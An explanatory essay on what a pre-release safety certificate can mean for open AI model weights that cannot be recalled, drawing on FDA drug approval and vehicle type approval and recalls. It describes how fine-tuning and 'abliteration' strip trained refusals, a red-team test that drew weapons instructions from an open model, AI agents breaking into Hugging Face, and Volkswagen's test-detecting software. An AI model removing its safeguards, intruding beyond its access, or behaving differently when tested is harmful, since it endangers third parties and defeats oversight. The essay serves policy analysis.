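# What a safety certificate can mean for open AI model weights that cannot be recalled

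## Open model weights and the idea of certifying them before release

An open-weight AI model is one whose developer has published its weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output, so that anyone can download, run and modify it. The Chinese companies Moonshot and DeepSeek publish such models, and Meta, OpenAI and Google each offer some. A certificate here means a dated statement by an independent body that a named model met a stated requirement under stated tests. Authorities already issue comparable statements for drugs, cars and aircraft. They can tolerate an occasional mistake because they can discover it after approval and then warn users, order repairs or stop sales. Much less of this is possible with public weights, because nobody can recall the copies. Whoever certifies them therefore has to be right before the release, or at least say truthfully how the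 certificate might be wrong.

### Weights, safeguards and fine-tuning

A language model produces text by performing a long series of calculations on the user's words, and the weights are the numbers it multiplies and adds along the way. A large model has billions of weights, which training adjusts gradually until the output is good. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* describes the weights as the model's knowledge. That is fair but incomplete, because the model's habits and refusals are in the same file, spread over the same numbers.

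The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers and sells access. Every request passes through those servers, so the developer can log it, block it or close the user's account. In 2026, Anthropic found that people had used its Claude models in ways that could support the development of biological weapons, banned the accounts and used what it learned to strengthen its protections. The user of an open model has the weights themselves. Justin Cappos, a security researcher at New York University, told CBS News that such a model is like a helper you "just get to take home". The developer doesn't have to release anything else, and many keep their training data and training code secret, so an outside evaluator can inspect the weights but may not know how they were produced.

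A safeguard is anything built into a model to stop it from helping with harmful tasks. The most common safeguard is a trained refusal, though some developers also try to remove dangerous knowledge before release. *Public Safety*, a 2024 analysis by NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, also counts content filters, lists of blocked words and screens for suspicious prompts as safeguards. When these are separate programs, a person can leave them out by running only the weights. Trained refusals are part of the weights, but anyone who has the weights can alter those refusals.

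The usual way to remove a model's refusals is fine-tuning, which means training the finished model further on new data. Someone supplies example requests with the answers they want, and a program repeatedly adjusts the weights slightly to bring the model's answers closer to those examples. Developers teach refusals in much the same way, and anyone with the weights can repeat the process with different examples. The model has little new to learn, because the refusals mostly hid an ability it had gained in earlier training. NTIA cites a 2023 experiment by Gade and colleagues, who removed the safety training from a mid-sized Meta model for less than $200 and preserved its performance. Others edit the weights directly to suppress refusals, a practice called "abliteration". CBS News found more than 8,000 models by searching for that word on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models.

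Fine-tuning can also add abilities. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security told NTIA that less than a month after the release of Evo, a model trained on DNA, somebody had fine-tuned it on the protein shells of a class of viruses that infect humans. The center concluded that a developer's decision to leave dangerous capabilities out of a model is "far from final" once the weights are public. So an evaluator who finds no dangerous ability in the released weights has not shown that one would be hard to add.

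Tamper resistance is the degree to which a safeguard survives deliberate changes to the weights. It depends on the attack budget, meaning the attacker's compute, data, money, skill and time. A safeguard may withstand a hobbyist with a few hundred dollars but fail within an afternoon against a funded laboratory, so calling a model tamper-resistant without specifying a budget conveys almost nothing. In 2024 NTIA thought that weakening a model's dangerous knowledge before release might work, but said that technical understanding of how well the various safeguards perform was limited. Researchers have since run many more tests of safeguards, but the results still depend on the attack budget.

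### Why publication cannot be undone

NTIA found that the release of weights "cannot feasibly be reversed". This is because copying a weight file costs almost nothing and every copy is as good as the original, so there is no unsold stock to hold back. Published weights spread around the world in minutes, according to the reporter Tony Peng, whom MacCarthy (2026) quotes in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* in order to dispute his view on bans.

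The copies also run offline, so the developer cannot close a user's account, read usage logs, or force an update. If the developer discovers a flaw, it can publish a corrected version, but the old file will still work, and someone who downloaded it for misuse is especially unlikely to replace it.

People also fine-tune a model, compress it or combine it with another, then publish the result under a new name. NTIA noted that these changes are hard to monitor unless the person who makes them uploads the modified model. If a hosting site deletes the original, the modified versions remain.

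The prominent parties to the current dispute all accept that released weights cannot be recalled. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in an Anthropic statement of July 2026 that "once weights are released they cannot be withdrawn". The technology companies that oppose restrictions concede, in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), that released weights are beyond the developer's control and that modified versions "are difficult to trace or reverse". *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) summarises the lawyers' view that developers lose control on publication and that the state can still act only at certain chokepoints. NTIA also judged in 2024 that no model then available gave more help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons than the internet did. That judgement concerned the models of that year,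 but NTIA's finding that release is irreversible still holds, because it does not depend on what a model can do.

### The parts of a certificate

A certificate has seven parts, and they fare differently once the weights are out.

| Part | What it settles | Does it presuppose that the model stays within reach? |
|---|---|---|
| Object | Which model the certificate covers | No for the published file, which anyone can identify by a digital fingerprint; yes for the copies in use, which their holders may have changed |
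| Requirement | What the model must not do, or how much tampering its safeguards must survive | No |
| Tests | Which attacks the evaluators tried, and with what attack budget | No |
| Issuer | Who vouches for the result | No |
| Date | When the tests took place, and so which attacks were known | No |
| Period of validity | Until when the issuer stands by the statement | Yes, if its end is meant to stop use of the model |
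| Power to revoke | Whether the issuer may cancel the statement early | Yes, if cancellation is meant to stop use of the model |

What a certificate states about the requirement, the tests, the issuer and the date was settled before release, so publishing the weights cannot make it false. If evaluators spent a given budget trying to break a given file and failed, that will always be true of that file.

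The issuer of a safety certificate can always revoke it or let it expire. In aviation, an aircraft without a valid certificate may not fly, and an inspector can find it. With public weights, the loss of a certificate affects only those who choose to heed it, such as a hosting site or a careful corporate buyer, and existing copies can still be run.

Open weights are hard to certify because users can change them after testing. A type certificate for a car is informative because the cars on the road closely resemble the car that the authority tested. Open weights match the tested model only for users who run the file unchanged, and the users with a reason to change it are the ones a certificate against misuse is about.

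Proposals that borrow from aviation can overlook the fact that open weights cannot be recalled. Amodei's essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) proposes mandatory tests for the most capable models in four areas: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. Under a system modelled on the US Federal Aviation Administration, a government agency or authorised private bodies would run the tests, and a release that failed the standard "should be blocked or reversed". An authority can do either to a model that runs on a company's servers, but it can only block the release of an open model before the weights are published.

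### Where the demand for tests before release stands

The argument about open weights intensified in July 2026, when Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open model that came close to the best American systems at a fraction of the cost. Officials in Washington considered sanctions and other restrictions. On 24 July a group of companies responded with the open letter that Microsoft hosts. The letter started with 25 companies and groups, according to The Next Web's *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights*, and had more than 270 signatories by 3 August, according to Microsoft. Anthropic did not sign, but Google and OpenAI joined within days, as Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* reported.

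The letter acknowledges that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" but argues against prohibiting them. It argues that because attackers use advanced AI, defenders need models of comparable ability. It also argues that a wide community can examine an open model, find its weaknesses and build protections, as happened with open-source software. Closed models, it adds, can fail in ways that outsiders cannot see.

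At least one good case supports the claim about defenders. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, Hugging Face used open models to investigate because closed models treated its reverse engineering as an attack and refused to help. The comparison with software is weaker. A firm installs a software patch to protect itself, but a model's failure to refuse harmful requests endangers third parties, and a user who wants the model to comply will not install the fix. Openness helps people find such flaws, which benefits honest users and the next model, but it does not fix the copies that hostile users already have.

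Amodei replied on 27 July that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open weights and that open models without dangerous capabilities were a public good. He asked for mandatory safety testing of "all sufficiently capable models, open and closed", with an exemption for less capable ones, such as those from startups and universities. He said the testing would have to be global and include China to be effective. He doubted the letter's claim that broad access necessarily favours defenders. He feared that in biology a capable model might help someone weaponise a virus quickly, while a defence takes years to produce and distribute. He presented this as a concern to be tested, and wanted evaluators to run experiments to find out whether open models pose a greater risk and whether new training methods can reduce it. Critics, including the White House adviser David Sacks, accused Anthropic of protecting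 its business. The signatories also have commercial interests; Nvidia, for example, sells chips.

The US government, by contrast, reportedly left open-weight models out of its pre-release review. An executive order of June 2026 had set up the voluntary review, in which companies submit their most advanced models before release, and officials described the framework to the companies privately on 4 August. The Straits Times' *China's open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* reported that Chinese open-weight models would be exempt, and Hess (2026), in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*, reported the same for American ones. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), which relays the American press, adds that the review covers only closed US models with leading cyber abilities, and that open models might have to undergo it later if their abilities jump. These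 accounts rely largely on unnamed sources, and the White House had no plan to publish the text, so the exact scope remains uncertain. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, defended a flexible scheme by arguing that a regulatory regime would be obsolete within 48 hours.

One common defence of the exemption is that testing open models is pointless, since anyone can remove the safeguards that passed the test. MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, answers that people can strip protections from closed models as well, and that the chance of removal is no reason to leave safeguards out. He is right that developers should build them in, but his answer does less to support certifying open models, because the provider of a closed model can still notice the removal and respond after the model has passed its test. A test of an open model therefore has to include removing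 the safeguards.

By early December 2026, proposals had gone further than the law. On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) set out five principles for legislation, including testing and auditing. According to InfoCom's summary, *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), state agencies or licensed third parties would run mandatory tests, and the authorities could in some circumstances stop a model's training or deployment. Companies would remain liable for harm even if they had complied. For open weights, the power to stop a release matters most because it can be used before copies spread. The plan was poorly received outside Anthropic, according to Terry (2026) in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi supports testing but notes that the major laboratories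 already test before release and doubts that such tests have much force. Any compulsory licence would also raise a constitutional question in the United States, because it is unclear whether weights count as speech, as Vagle (2026) observes in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*.

The testing institutions are also underdeveloped. The Commerce Department's testing centre, now called CAISSI, had no permanent head in November and had stopped publishing its research, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). Sayash Kapoor, a researcher who studies evaluations, told the agency that there is no standard process for testing how safely AI agents act in the real world.

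Private groups have begun to publish safety comparisons of AI models. On 1 December, Nvidia released Model Risk Bench, a set of shared tests developed with Microsoft and others. Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models* reports that its list of risks also feeds a public leaderboard of open and closed models. The startup Gray Swan launched a tracker with 17 benchmarks the same week, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. Gray Swan's co-founder Zico Kolter had in mind companies that host an open model themselves and want to know that it behaves reasonably "by default". Scores are useful to such companies because they do not want to remove the safeguards. Scores become a certificate only when somebody sets a requirement and vouches that a named model met it. None of the bodies in the coverage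 of this dispute up to early December 2026 does that for open weights.

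## What drug approval and vehicle type approval do after the certificate is issued

Drug regulators and vehicle authorities knowingly approve products on incomplete evidence, and they have designed much of their work to deal with what they learn afterward. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for licensing advanced AI models, defines approval regulation as a scheme in which a firm cannot legally market a product until a regulator approves it based on experiments that demonstrate its safety. That definition leaves out everything the regulator does after approval.

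In 1937, when American law did not require approval for new drugs, the S.E. Massengill Company began selling a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a treatment for strep throat. The company had checked only its flavour, appearance and fragrance. The medicine contained diethylene glycol, a deadly compound found in antifreeze. After doctors in Oklahoma reported deaths, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sent nearly all its inspectors and chemists to retrieve the shipments. *Certified Safe* recounts that they recovered all 234 gallons that remained, but more than 100 people had died. The next year Congress laid the basis for modern drug law by requiring companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug. The episode is usually cited as an argument for testing first, and it is a good one, but it also shows that even such a thorough recall could not help people who had already drunk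 the medicine.

### What trials find before approval

A drug company first tests a new drug on small numbers of people to learn about dose and obvious side effects. It then runs larger "pivotal" trials, which usually compare the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment. The FDA has traditionally wanted at least two adequate and well-controlled trials, according to *Analysis of Postapproval Clinical Trials of Therapeutics*.

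Most of these trials enrol fewer than 1,000 people and follow them for six months or less, according to a report in The Hospitalist on work by Joseph Ross and his colleagues at Yale. An injury that affects one patient in 5,000 will probably not occur in a trial of that size, and an injury that takes three years to develop cannot show up in six months. Trial organisers also tend to exclude people who are pregnant, very old or seriously ill with another condition, some of whom will take the drug once it is on sale.

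The FDA's reviewers then judge whether the drug's benefits outweigh its risks for a particular group of patients. Heart damage in one patient in fifty may be an acceptable risk for a cancer drug but would not be for a hay fever tablet. The label records the terms of this judgement: who should take the drug, for what, at what dose and with what warnings. Because approval depends on the balance of benefit and risk, new evidence about either can undo it even if the drug has not changed.

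### How the FDA finds harm later and what it can do about it

The oldest source of evidence after approval is the individual report. A doctor or patient who suspects that a drug has caused an injury can tell the FDA, and a manufacturer that hears of such a case must report it. FDA staff search the resulting database for drugs that are reported unusually often with a particular injury. This works well for rare and striking events, such as liver failure in an otherwise healthy person, but badly for common ones, because a few extra heart attacks among elderly patients look like ordinary heart attacks. Many injuries are never reported, and the database omits people who took the drug without harm, so nobody can use it to calculate how often an injury happens.

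The FDA's Sentinel system fills part of that gap. Congress called for active monitoring in 2007, and the FDA launched the full system in 2016. Health insurers and medical organisations keep their own records of prescriptions, diagnoses and hospital stays in a common format. When the FDA has a question, such as whether one blood thinner causes more bleeding than another, it sends each partner the same program. Each partner runs it locally and returns summary results, so the patients' files stay where they are. The FDA can then compare rates among large numbers of users without waiting for a doctor to suspect a problem. The system depends on insurers and medical organisations recording nearly every prescription and hospital stay, at least for billing.

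The FDA can also require the manufacturer to carry out further studies, under four separate legal authorities. *Analysis of Postapproval Clinical Trials of Therapeutics* describes a shift over the past decade towards "life-cycle evaluation", in which more of the evidence about a drug arrives after it is on the market. Companies have meanwhile made more use of fast approval pathways, which often accept fewer and shorter trials. The extra evidence partly replaces evidence that the FDA would once have wanted before approval.

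If a new risk emerges, the mildest response is to change the label. The FDA may add a warning, tell doctors to test patients' blood regularly, or exclude a group of vulnerable patients. For the most serious risks, it requires a boxed warning at the top of the label. It can also send a safety communication to doctors and the public. These measures only supply information, and they rely on busy doctors to read and act on it.

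Restricted distribution gives the FDA more control. Under a programme called a Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy, it can require that only registered doctors prescribe a drug, that only certain pharmacies dispense it, or that patients undergo tests before each new supply. Thalidomide, the best-known example, caused severe birth defects around 1960, which led Congress to tighten drug law again in 1962. American doctors can now prescribe it for a complication of leprosy and for a blood cancer. Patients who could become pregnant must take regular pregnancy tests to receive it, and the drug can be used acceptably only because pharmacists can refuse to dispense it.

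The last resort is withdrawal, when the company stops supplying the drug and pharmacies return their stock. The FDA usually asks the company to do this voluntarily, because revoking an approval without its consent requires formal notice and the chance of a hearing. A halt can be temporary. According to *Postmarketing safety of orphan drugs*, the makers of the leukaemia drug Iclusig suspended sales in 2013 because of life-threatening blood clots. The drug returned after two months because its benefits still seemed to outweigh the danger for a narrow group of patients.

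### How often approved drugs turn out to carry new risks

The standard American count of drug safety problems after approval comes from a 2017 paper by Nicholas Downing and colleagues in the medical journal JAMA. Katheride's post *Many Drugs Face Safety Issues After FDA Approval* reproduces the abstract. The team followed all 222 novel drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 through 2010, of which 183 were conventional pharmaceuticals and 39 were biologics (drugs derived from living organisms). Follow-up lasted until February 2017, with a median of 11.7 years. The team counted withdrawals for safety reasons, new or strengthened boxed warnings, and FDA safety communications.

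Downing and colleagues found 123 such events, which affected 71 of the drugs, or 32%. The median time from approval to a drug's first event was 4.2 years. There were 61 boxed warnings, 59 safety communications and 3 withdrawals, so the FDA mostly added or corrected important information and took fewer than one drug in seventy off the market for safety. Most of the affected drugs remained worth taking with better instructions, so it would be unfair to the FDA to call the 32% a failure rate. Downing told Pharmacy Times that the analysis highlighted a "residual uncertainty about the risks and benefits of new drugs" at the time of approval.

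The rate of later events was 2.2 times as high for drugs with accelerated approval, 1.9 times as high for drugs that the FDA approved close to its regulatory deadline, and nearly four times as high for psychiatric drugs. However, drugs that the FDA reviewed in under 200 days had fewer than half as many events as the others, perhaps because the agency can be quick when the evidence is clear. These are associations, and the study cannot separate drugs that were more dangerous from drugs that people watched more closely.

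European figures for the same years look similar. *Inconsistencies among European Union Pharmaceutical Regulator Safety Communications* covers 185 new drugs that European authorities approved from 2001 to 2010. By April 2013, at least one of four national regulators had issued a safety communication or recorded a withdrawal for 53 of them (28.6%). Five drugs left the market in at least some of the four countries. The national differences are more troubling than the total, because a risk known in one country evidently did not always lead to a warning in another. The French regulator issued communications for 50 of the drugs and the Spanish regulator for 21, and all four regulators did so for only 17 of the 53.

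Outright withdrawals are somewhat more frequent in other samples, though still rare. In Canada, companies or regulators withdrew 22 of the 528 new active substances approved between 1990 and 2009 (4.2%), 19 of them for safety reasons, according to *How safe are new drugs?*. Withdrawal can also take a long time. *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions* gives a median of 10 years from launch to first withdrawal for drugs introduced after 1960, although the median time to the first published report of an adverse reaction was only 4 years. The sample contains only drugs that were eventually withdrawn, so these figures don't describe the average drug, but they do show that regulators and companies often need years to get from a first report to a decision.

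*Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA’s Accelerated Approval* (Mooghali, Wallach and colleagues, 2026) covers 52 cancer drugs given accelerated approval from 2011 to 2020, with follow-up until April 2025. The FDA took later safety action on 36 of them (69%), after a median of 2.2 years. This figure is much higher than Downing's partly because it includes ordinary warnings and precautions, which account for most of the total. Six drugs received new boxed warnings, and two left the market for safety reasons. The study had no comparison group of cancer drugs with standard approval, so its results can't show how much of the 69% was due to the faster pathway.

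The FDA had ordered follow-up studies that included safety analyses for 13 of the 52 drugs. Of these 13, 12 later had a safety action, compared with 24 of the other 39. Mooghali and colleagues suggest that proactive monitoring may help to find harm. The FDA may also have ordered safety analyses for the drugs it was already worried about. If Mooghali and colleagues are even partly right, a product may have no reported problems because nobody has studied it.

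### Approving first and completing the evidence later

Accelerated approval makes explicit that drug approval is provisional. The FDA grants it to drugs for serious or life-threatening conditions based on a surrogate marker, a measurement that researchers expect to predict a real benefit. For instance, a trial may show within months that a drug shrinks tumours but take years to show that patients live longer. The FDA lets the company sell the drug in the meantime and requires further studies to confirm the benefit. It converts the approval to a traditional one if the studies succeed and can withdraw it if they don't.

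Of the 52 cancer drugs that Mooghali and colleagues examined, 33 had converted to traditional approval for their original use by the time of the study, 11 had lost approval for that use, and 8 were still waiting. Only one of the 11 was withdrawn for safety, so withdrawals under this pathway are mostly for other reasons, such as a failure to confirm that the drug helps. Patients had been taking these drugs, with all their side effects, while it was still unclear whether they helped.

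The European Union's counterpart is the conditional marketing authorisation. It is available for drugs that address an unmet medical need, if the benefit of having the drug immediately outweighs the risk of incomplete data and the company can probably supply the missing data later. It lasts one year, and the authorities renew it only after reviewing whether the company has met its obligations and whether the drug's benefits still outweigh its risks. The American approval, by contrast, stands until someone withdraws it. An expiry date is effective for drugs because pharmacies depend on further deliveries.

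Obeticholic acid, which Intercept Pharmaceuticals sold as Ocaliva, passed through most of the stages described so far. It treated primary biliary cholangitis, an autoimmune disease that gradually destroys the bile ducts in the liver. The FDA gave it accelerated approval in 2016 for adults who could not tolerate the usual drug or had not responded well enough to it. The surrogate marker was the level of an enzyme in the blood. In 2018 the FDA added a boxed warning because some patients with poor liver function were receiving too high a dose.

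In 2021 the FDA identified 25 cases of serious liver injury, including liver failure and transplant, and restricted Ocaliva to patients without advanced cirrhosis, according to epocrates' *Manufacturer pulls Ocaliva from U.S. market at request of FDA* (2025). In September 2024, FDA staff reviewers found fault with the results of the confirmatory trial, as MDedge reports. Post-approval data also showed higher risks of liver transplant and death among treated patients, according to Myshko (2025), in *Intercept Withdraws Ocaliva from Market After FDA Raises Safety Concerns*. In Europe, the Commission decided in 2024 to revoke the drug's conditional authorisation, and the company that held the European rights contested the decision in court.

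The FDA eventually asked Intercept to withdraw Ocaliva voluntarily. Intercept complied but still disagreed with the FDA about the drug's balance of benefit and risk (Fierce Pharma, *Intercept, after many setbacks, pulls liver disease drug Ocaliva in US*). The company announced the withdrawal on 11 September 2025, and the FDA also put all US trials of the drug on hold (HMP Global Learning Network, *Obeticholic Acid Withdrawn From US Market for PBC*). Ocaliva left the US market on 14 November (Intercept Pharmaceuticals, 2025).

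Over nine years, the FDA was thus able to narrow the drug's use and finally end it, which is a real achievement of the system, though a slow one. The 2021 restriction protected patients with advanced cirrhosis from then on, but it could not undo the liver injuries that had already occurred. Even with years of data from trials and ordinary use, Intercept and the FDA still disagreed at the end about whether the drug did more good than harm.

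### Vehicle type approval in the European Union

A car is easier to judge than a drug because engineers know how it is supposed to work and can crash-test as many as they like. But the authority tests only a few cars, and the manufacturer then builds hundreds of thousands. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2018/858 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2018), the authority therefore approves a type of vehicle, meaning a group of vehicles that share certain essential features, and then checks that the cars in production still belong to that type.

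The manufacturer applies to the approval authority of one member state. If that authority refuses the type, the manufacturer may not apply in another. The manufacturer submits a folder that describes the vehicle in detail, and a designated testing laboratory, which the regulation calls a technical service, tests vehicles that are representative of the type. The authority must also verify that the factory has arrangements to keep production consistent. It must refuse approval if it finds that the vehicle presents a serious risk to safety, even if the vehicle meets every technical requirement. Once the type has its certificate, the manufacturer issues a certificate of conformity with each car, which certifies that the car matches the approved type.

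Checks of what comes off the production line are called conformity of production. The authority tests samples from the manufacturer's premises at intervals set by detailed rules, or at least once every three years if the rules set none. If a test allows a range of conditions, the testers must pick values within it at random, which makes it harder to build a car that does well only under expected conditions. The testers also have access to the car's software and algorithms. A manufacturer that changes anything recorded in the approval documents must tell the authority, which decides whether the old approval can cover the change or a new one is needed.

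In the European Union, a market surveillance authority checks vehicles that are already on the market. It may belong to the same organisation as the approval authority, but their roles must be strictly separate. Each member state must test at least one vehicle for every 40,000 new registrations in the previous year, and never fewer than five. A country with 2.8 million registrations would have to run at least 70 tests. This is a small sample of the cars on the road, but a design defect should appear in every car of the type, so one well-chosen test can reveal it. The authorities must also take account of complaints and test results from recognised outside parties.

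When authorities suspect a serious risk or a breach of the rules, the approval authority reviews the type approval and can correct or withdraw it. The surveillance authority must warn users of hazards. An importer whose vehicles do not conform must make them conform, withdraw them from the market or recall them, as appropriate. For ten years after a vehicle goes on the market, every business in the supply chain must be able to tell the authorities who supplied the vehicle to it and which business it then supplied. An importer or distributor that modifies a vehicle so that it may no longer comply takes on the manufacturer's duties.

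Type approvals can also lapse. If the documents for a car or van have not changed for seven years, the authority has to check that the type still meets all relevant rules. The approval becomes invalid if the type fails this check or cannot meet new mandatory requirements. The manufacturer can then no longer sell new vehicles of that type for use on the road. This does not by itself take vehicles already sold off the road, so dangerous ones still have to be recalled.

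### Self-certification and recalls in the United States

Since the 1960s, US federal law has left manufacturers to certify that their vehicles meet federal safety standards, with no government safety approval before a model goes on sale. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) buys and tests some vehicles, investigates complaints and can compel a recall. Because so little is checked before sale, the system depends heavily on correcting problems afterwards, and it has therefore produced unusually good data on how well that works.

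A recall begins when NHTSA or the manufacturer determines that a vehicle has a safety defect or breaches a safety standard. NHTSA's *Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates* (2025) describes the next steps. The manufacturer files a report identifying the vehicles, the problem and a free remedy. Within 60 days it must write to the owners by first-class mail. If no repair is ready by then, it sends an interim notice and writes again when one is available. It then reports the number of repaired vehicles for eight consecutive quarters, followed by three annual reports.

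Manufacturers launched 891 vehicle recalls in 2025, covering 29.3 million vehicles, according to NHTSA's *2025 Annual Report Safety Recalls* (2026). In 2024 they launched 950, covering 29.4 million. NHTSA says it influenced 102 of the 2025 recalls, and those 102 covered about half the vehicles. It classes 649 of the 891 as recalls for defects and 242 as recalls for failing to comply with a standard. So most recalls do not begin with a finding that the vehicle breaks a written rule, and a perfect test against those rules would have missed many of the problems.

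Many recalled cars never get the repair. NHTSA found that major manufacturers had fixed 61% of the light vehicles they recalled between 2010 and 2022 by the fifth quarter of reporting. Rates for individual years ranged from a low of 52% in 2015 to a high of 69% in 2022. NHTSA's newer report gives an average completion rate of 73.4% for recalls from 2024, but that figure covers all types of vehicle, including lorries and school buses, so it is not directly comparable with the earlier ones.

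The calculated repair rate can also overstate the share of recalled vehicles that have been repaired. NHTSA divides the number of repaired vehicles by the number recalled, after subtracting from the recalled total those that the manufacturer reports as exported, stolen, scrapped or otherwise unreachable. This is reasonable for judging a manufacturer's effort, but an exported car may still be on the road in another country with its defect. NHTSA also says that it cannot verify the numbers of repaired or subtracted vehicles that manufacturers report.

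A vehicle's age is the best predictor of whether its owner gets the repair. In recalls from 2018 to 2022, owners had 84% of the vehicles fixed when the oldest was no more than three years old, but only 34% when the oldest was ten or more. New cars go back for servicing to a dealer who knows the buyer's address, while older cars have changed hands and go to independent garages. Delay also lowers the completion rate, from roughly 67% when the manufacturer had a remedy within 60 days to roughly 45% when it took more than a year. The slow recalls tend to be large. From 2021 to 2025, NHTSA counted a final remedy in under two months for 79% of recalls, but those recalls covered only 53% of the vehicles.

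The recalls of Takata air bags, the largest of recent decades, had nearly all of these problems. The inflators could rupture and throw metal at the driver, and the affected cars were up to 20 years old. There were not enough replacement parts, so NHTSA prioritized cars by age and exposure to heat and humidity. Between 2010 and 2022, Mercedes-Benz had a completion rate of 12% for its Takata recalls and 70% for its other recalls. Rates across the industry have improved considerably since 2018, partly because of NHTSA's schedule and because manufacturers worked harder to find and persuade owners.

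Recalls of tyres, child seats and other equipment have lower completion rates than vehicle recalls, and NHTSA attributes this mainly to registration. Nearly every car owner registers with a state authority, so their addresses are easy to find, but few people register a child seat. A manufacturer willing to provide a free repair can therefore still fail because it doesn't know who the owners are. NHTSA publishes the completion rate for each recall in its *Annual List of Recall Completion Rates*, so the public can see which repairs have stalled.

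Manufacturers can now repair some cars without the owner doing anything, by sending them new software over a wireless connection. In 2025 they issued recalls covering about 4.4 million vehicles that these over-the-air updates could wholly or partly fix. This comes closest to what the developer of a closed AI model can do on its own servers. The updates can't repair mechanical faults such as a cracked axle, and they depend on the manufacturer keeping a connection to the car after selling it.

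### The Volkswagen diesels

The discussion so far assumes that a product behaves in use roughly as it did in the test, but Volkswagen's diesel cars did not. They had passed official emissions tests in both the United States and Europe. American vehicle safety rules rely on self-certification, but the Environmental Protection Agency certifies exhaust emissions before sale, and European authorities included emissions in their type approval.

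In 2014 researchers at West Virginia University published emissions measurements they had taken with portable equipment while driving diesel cars on ordinary roads. Two Volkswagen models emitted many times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, which irritate the lungs and contribute to smog. Californian and federal officials pressed the company for an explanation. In September 2015 it admitted that the cars contained a "defeat device", software that recognised the laboratory test from signs such as the movement of the steering wheel. The software ran the emission controls fully during the test and weakened them on the road, where emissions could reach 40 times the limit. Volkswagen said that about 11 million cars worldwide had such software.

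Repeating the same sort of laboratory test on more cars would never have revealed this. The test result was accurate for test conditions but misleading about the car in traffic. The researchers could expose the difference because they could obtain ordinary cars and drive them, and the authorities could act on it because they could identify the cars and their owners.

The remedy varied by country. Under a 2016 settlement, American owners of nearly half a million two-litre cars could sell them back to Volkswagen or keep them and have them modified once regulators had approved a modification. The company had to remove or modify 85% of those cars by mid-2019 or pay more. In Germany, the vehicle authority ordered a recall of about 2.4 million cars, and the usual remedy was a software update with no offer to buy the car back. Some owners refused the update because they feared it would damage their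 engines, and local authorities were able to bar some of those cars from the road because each had a registration and a number plate.

Neither remedy could remove the pollution that the cars had already emitted. In the United States, Volkswagen also had to pay $2.7 billion into a fund to reduce nitrogen oxides from other sources, such as old lorries and buses. This compensation was perhaps the best that anyone could do by then, but it could not undo any harm to people who had already breathed the polluted air.

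The European Commission proposed what became the 2018 regulation a few months after the scandal broke. Its preamble, which EU Monitor reproduces, refers only to "recent problems" that had revealed weaknesses in type approval. The European Union had also concluded from an earlier assessment that type approval needed to be paired with market surveillance and that the recall procedures needed clarifying. Still, several of the new rules seem to respond to the Volkswagen scandal. The Commission can now test cars itself, including privately owned cars if the owners agree, but may not use the laboratory that performed the original approval test. Manufacturers must hand over the settings needed to repeat the original test conditions. An approval based on falsified results or withheld data becomes invalid.

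### Four functions that make approval provisional

After approval, drug and vehicle regulators both rely on detecting harm, tracing units, correcting them and stopping further supply. These functions depend on one another. Stopping supply prevents new exposure but leaves the units already supplied in use, and a correction helps only if somebody can find the people who need it.

A manufacturer can often repair a defective car after selling it, because the car lasts for years and carries an identification number. Regulators can't take back a drug that a patient has swallowed, so they can protect that patient only from further doses. But stopping the supply of a drug soon ends most of its use, because patients run out, whereas a car with a known defect can stay on the road for another fifteen years.

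| Function | Drugs | Vehicles | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting harm | Reports from doctors and patients, health records searched through Sentinel, required follow-up studies | Complaints, defect investigations, production checks, tests of cars on the market | Half of the first safety events in Downing's count came more than 4.2 years after approval; Volkswagen's cars passed the official tests |
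| Tracing units | Pharmacy and prescription records, batch numbers, patient registers for some restricted drugs | Identification numbers, owner registration, supply records | Owners move or sell their cars; few people register child seats |
| Correcting units | New warnings, lower doses, limits on who may take the drug; returned stock | Free repair, software update, occasionally a buyback | Nobody can take back a swallowed dose; owners left 39% of recalled light vehicles from major makers without a recorded repair by the fifth quarter |
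| Stopping supply | Suspension or withdrawal from the market | Withdrawal of type approval, halt to sales | Ocaliva stayed on the American market for nine years; cars already sold remain in use |

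## What can still be monitored, corrected or withdrawn once weights are public

Drug and vehicle regulators can correct their mistakes because they can detect harm, trace individual units, fix them and stop further supply. Each of these remains possible in part after model weights are published. Outsiders can still find flaws, websites count downloads, developers can release better versions and hosts can delete files. But nearly all of this depends on users cooperating.

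### Detecting harm without usage logs

When Anthropic released its closed model Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it began keeping customers' data for 30 days so that its staff could study successful attacks and shut them down, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The developer of an open model has no such records for copies that others run. A company that runs an open model for paying customers can keep such records, but only for requests that reach its own servers.

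Much of the remaining evidence comes from outside researchers. CBS News reported that the security company Mindgard spent a week testing Moonshot's open model Kimi 2.6 and got it to produce instructions for bombs and chemical weapons. Mindgard alerted Moonshot but had not heard back by the time of the report. Anyone with suitable hardware can run such tests without asking the developer. The tests show what someone could get from the model, but they don't measure how many people have tried.

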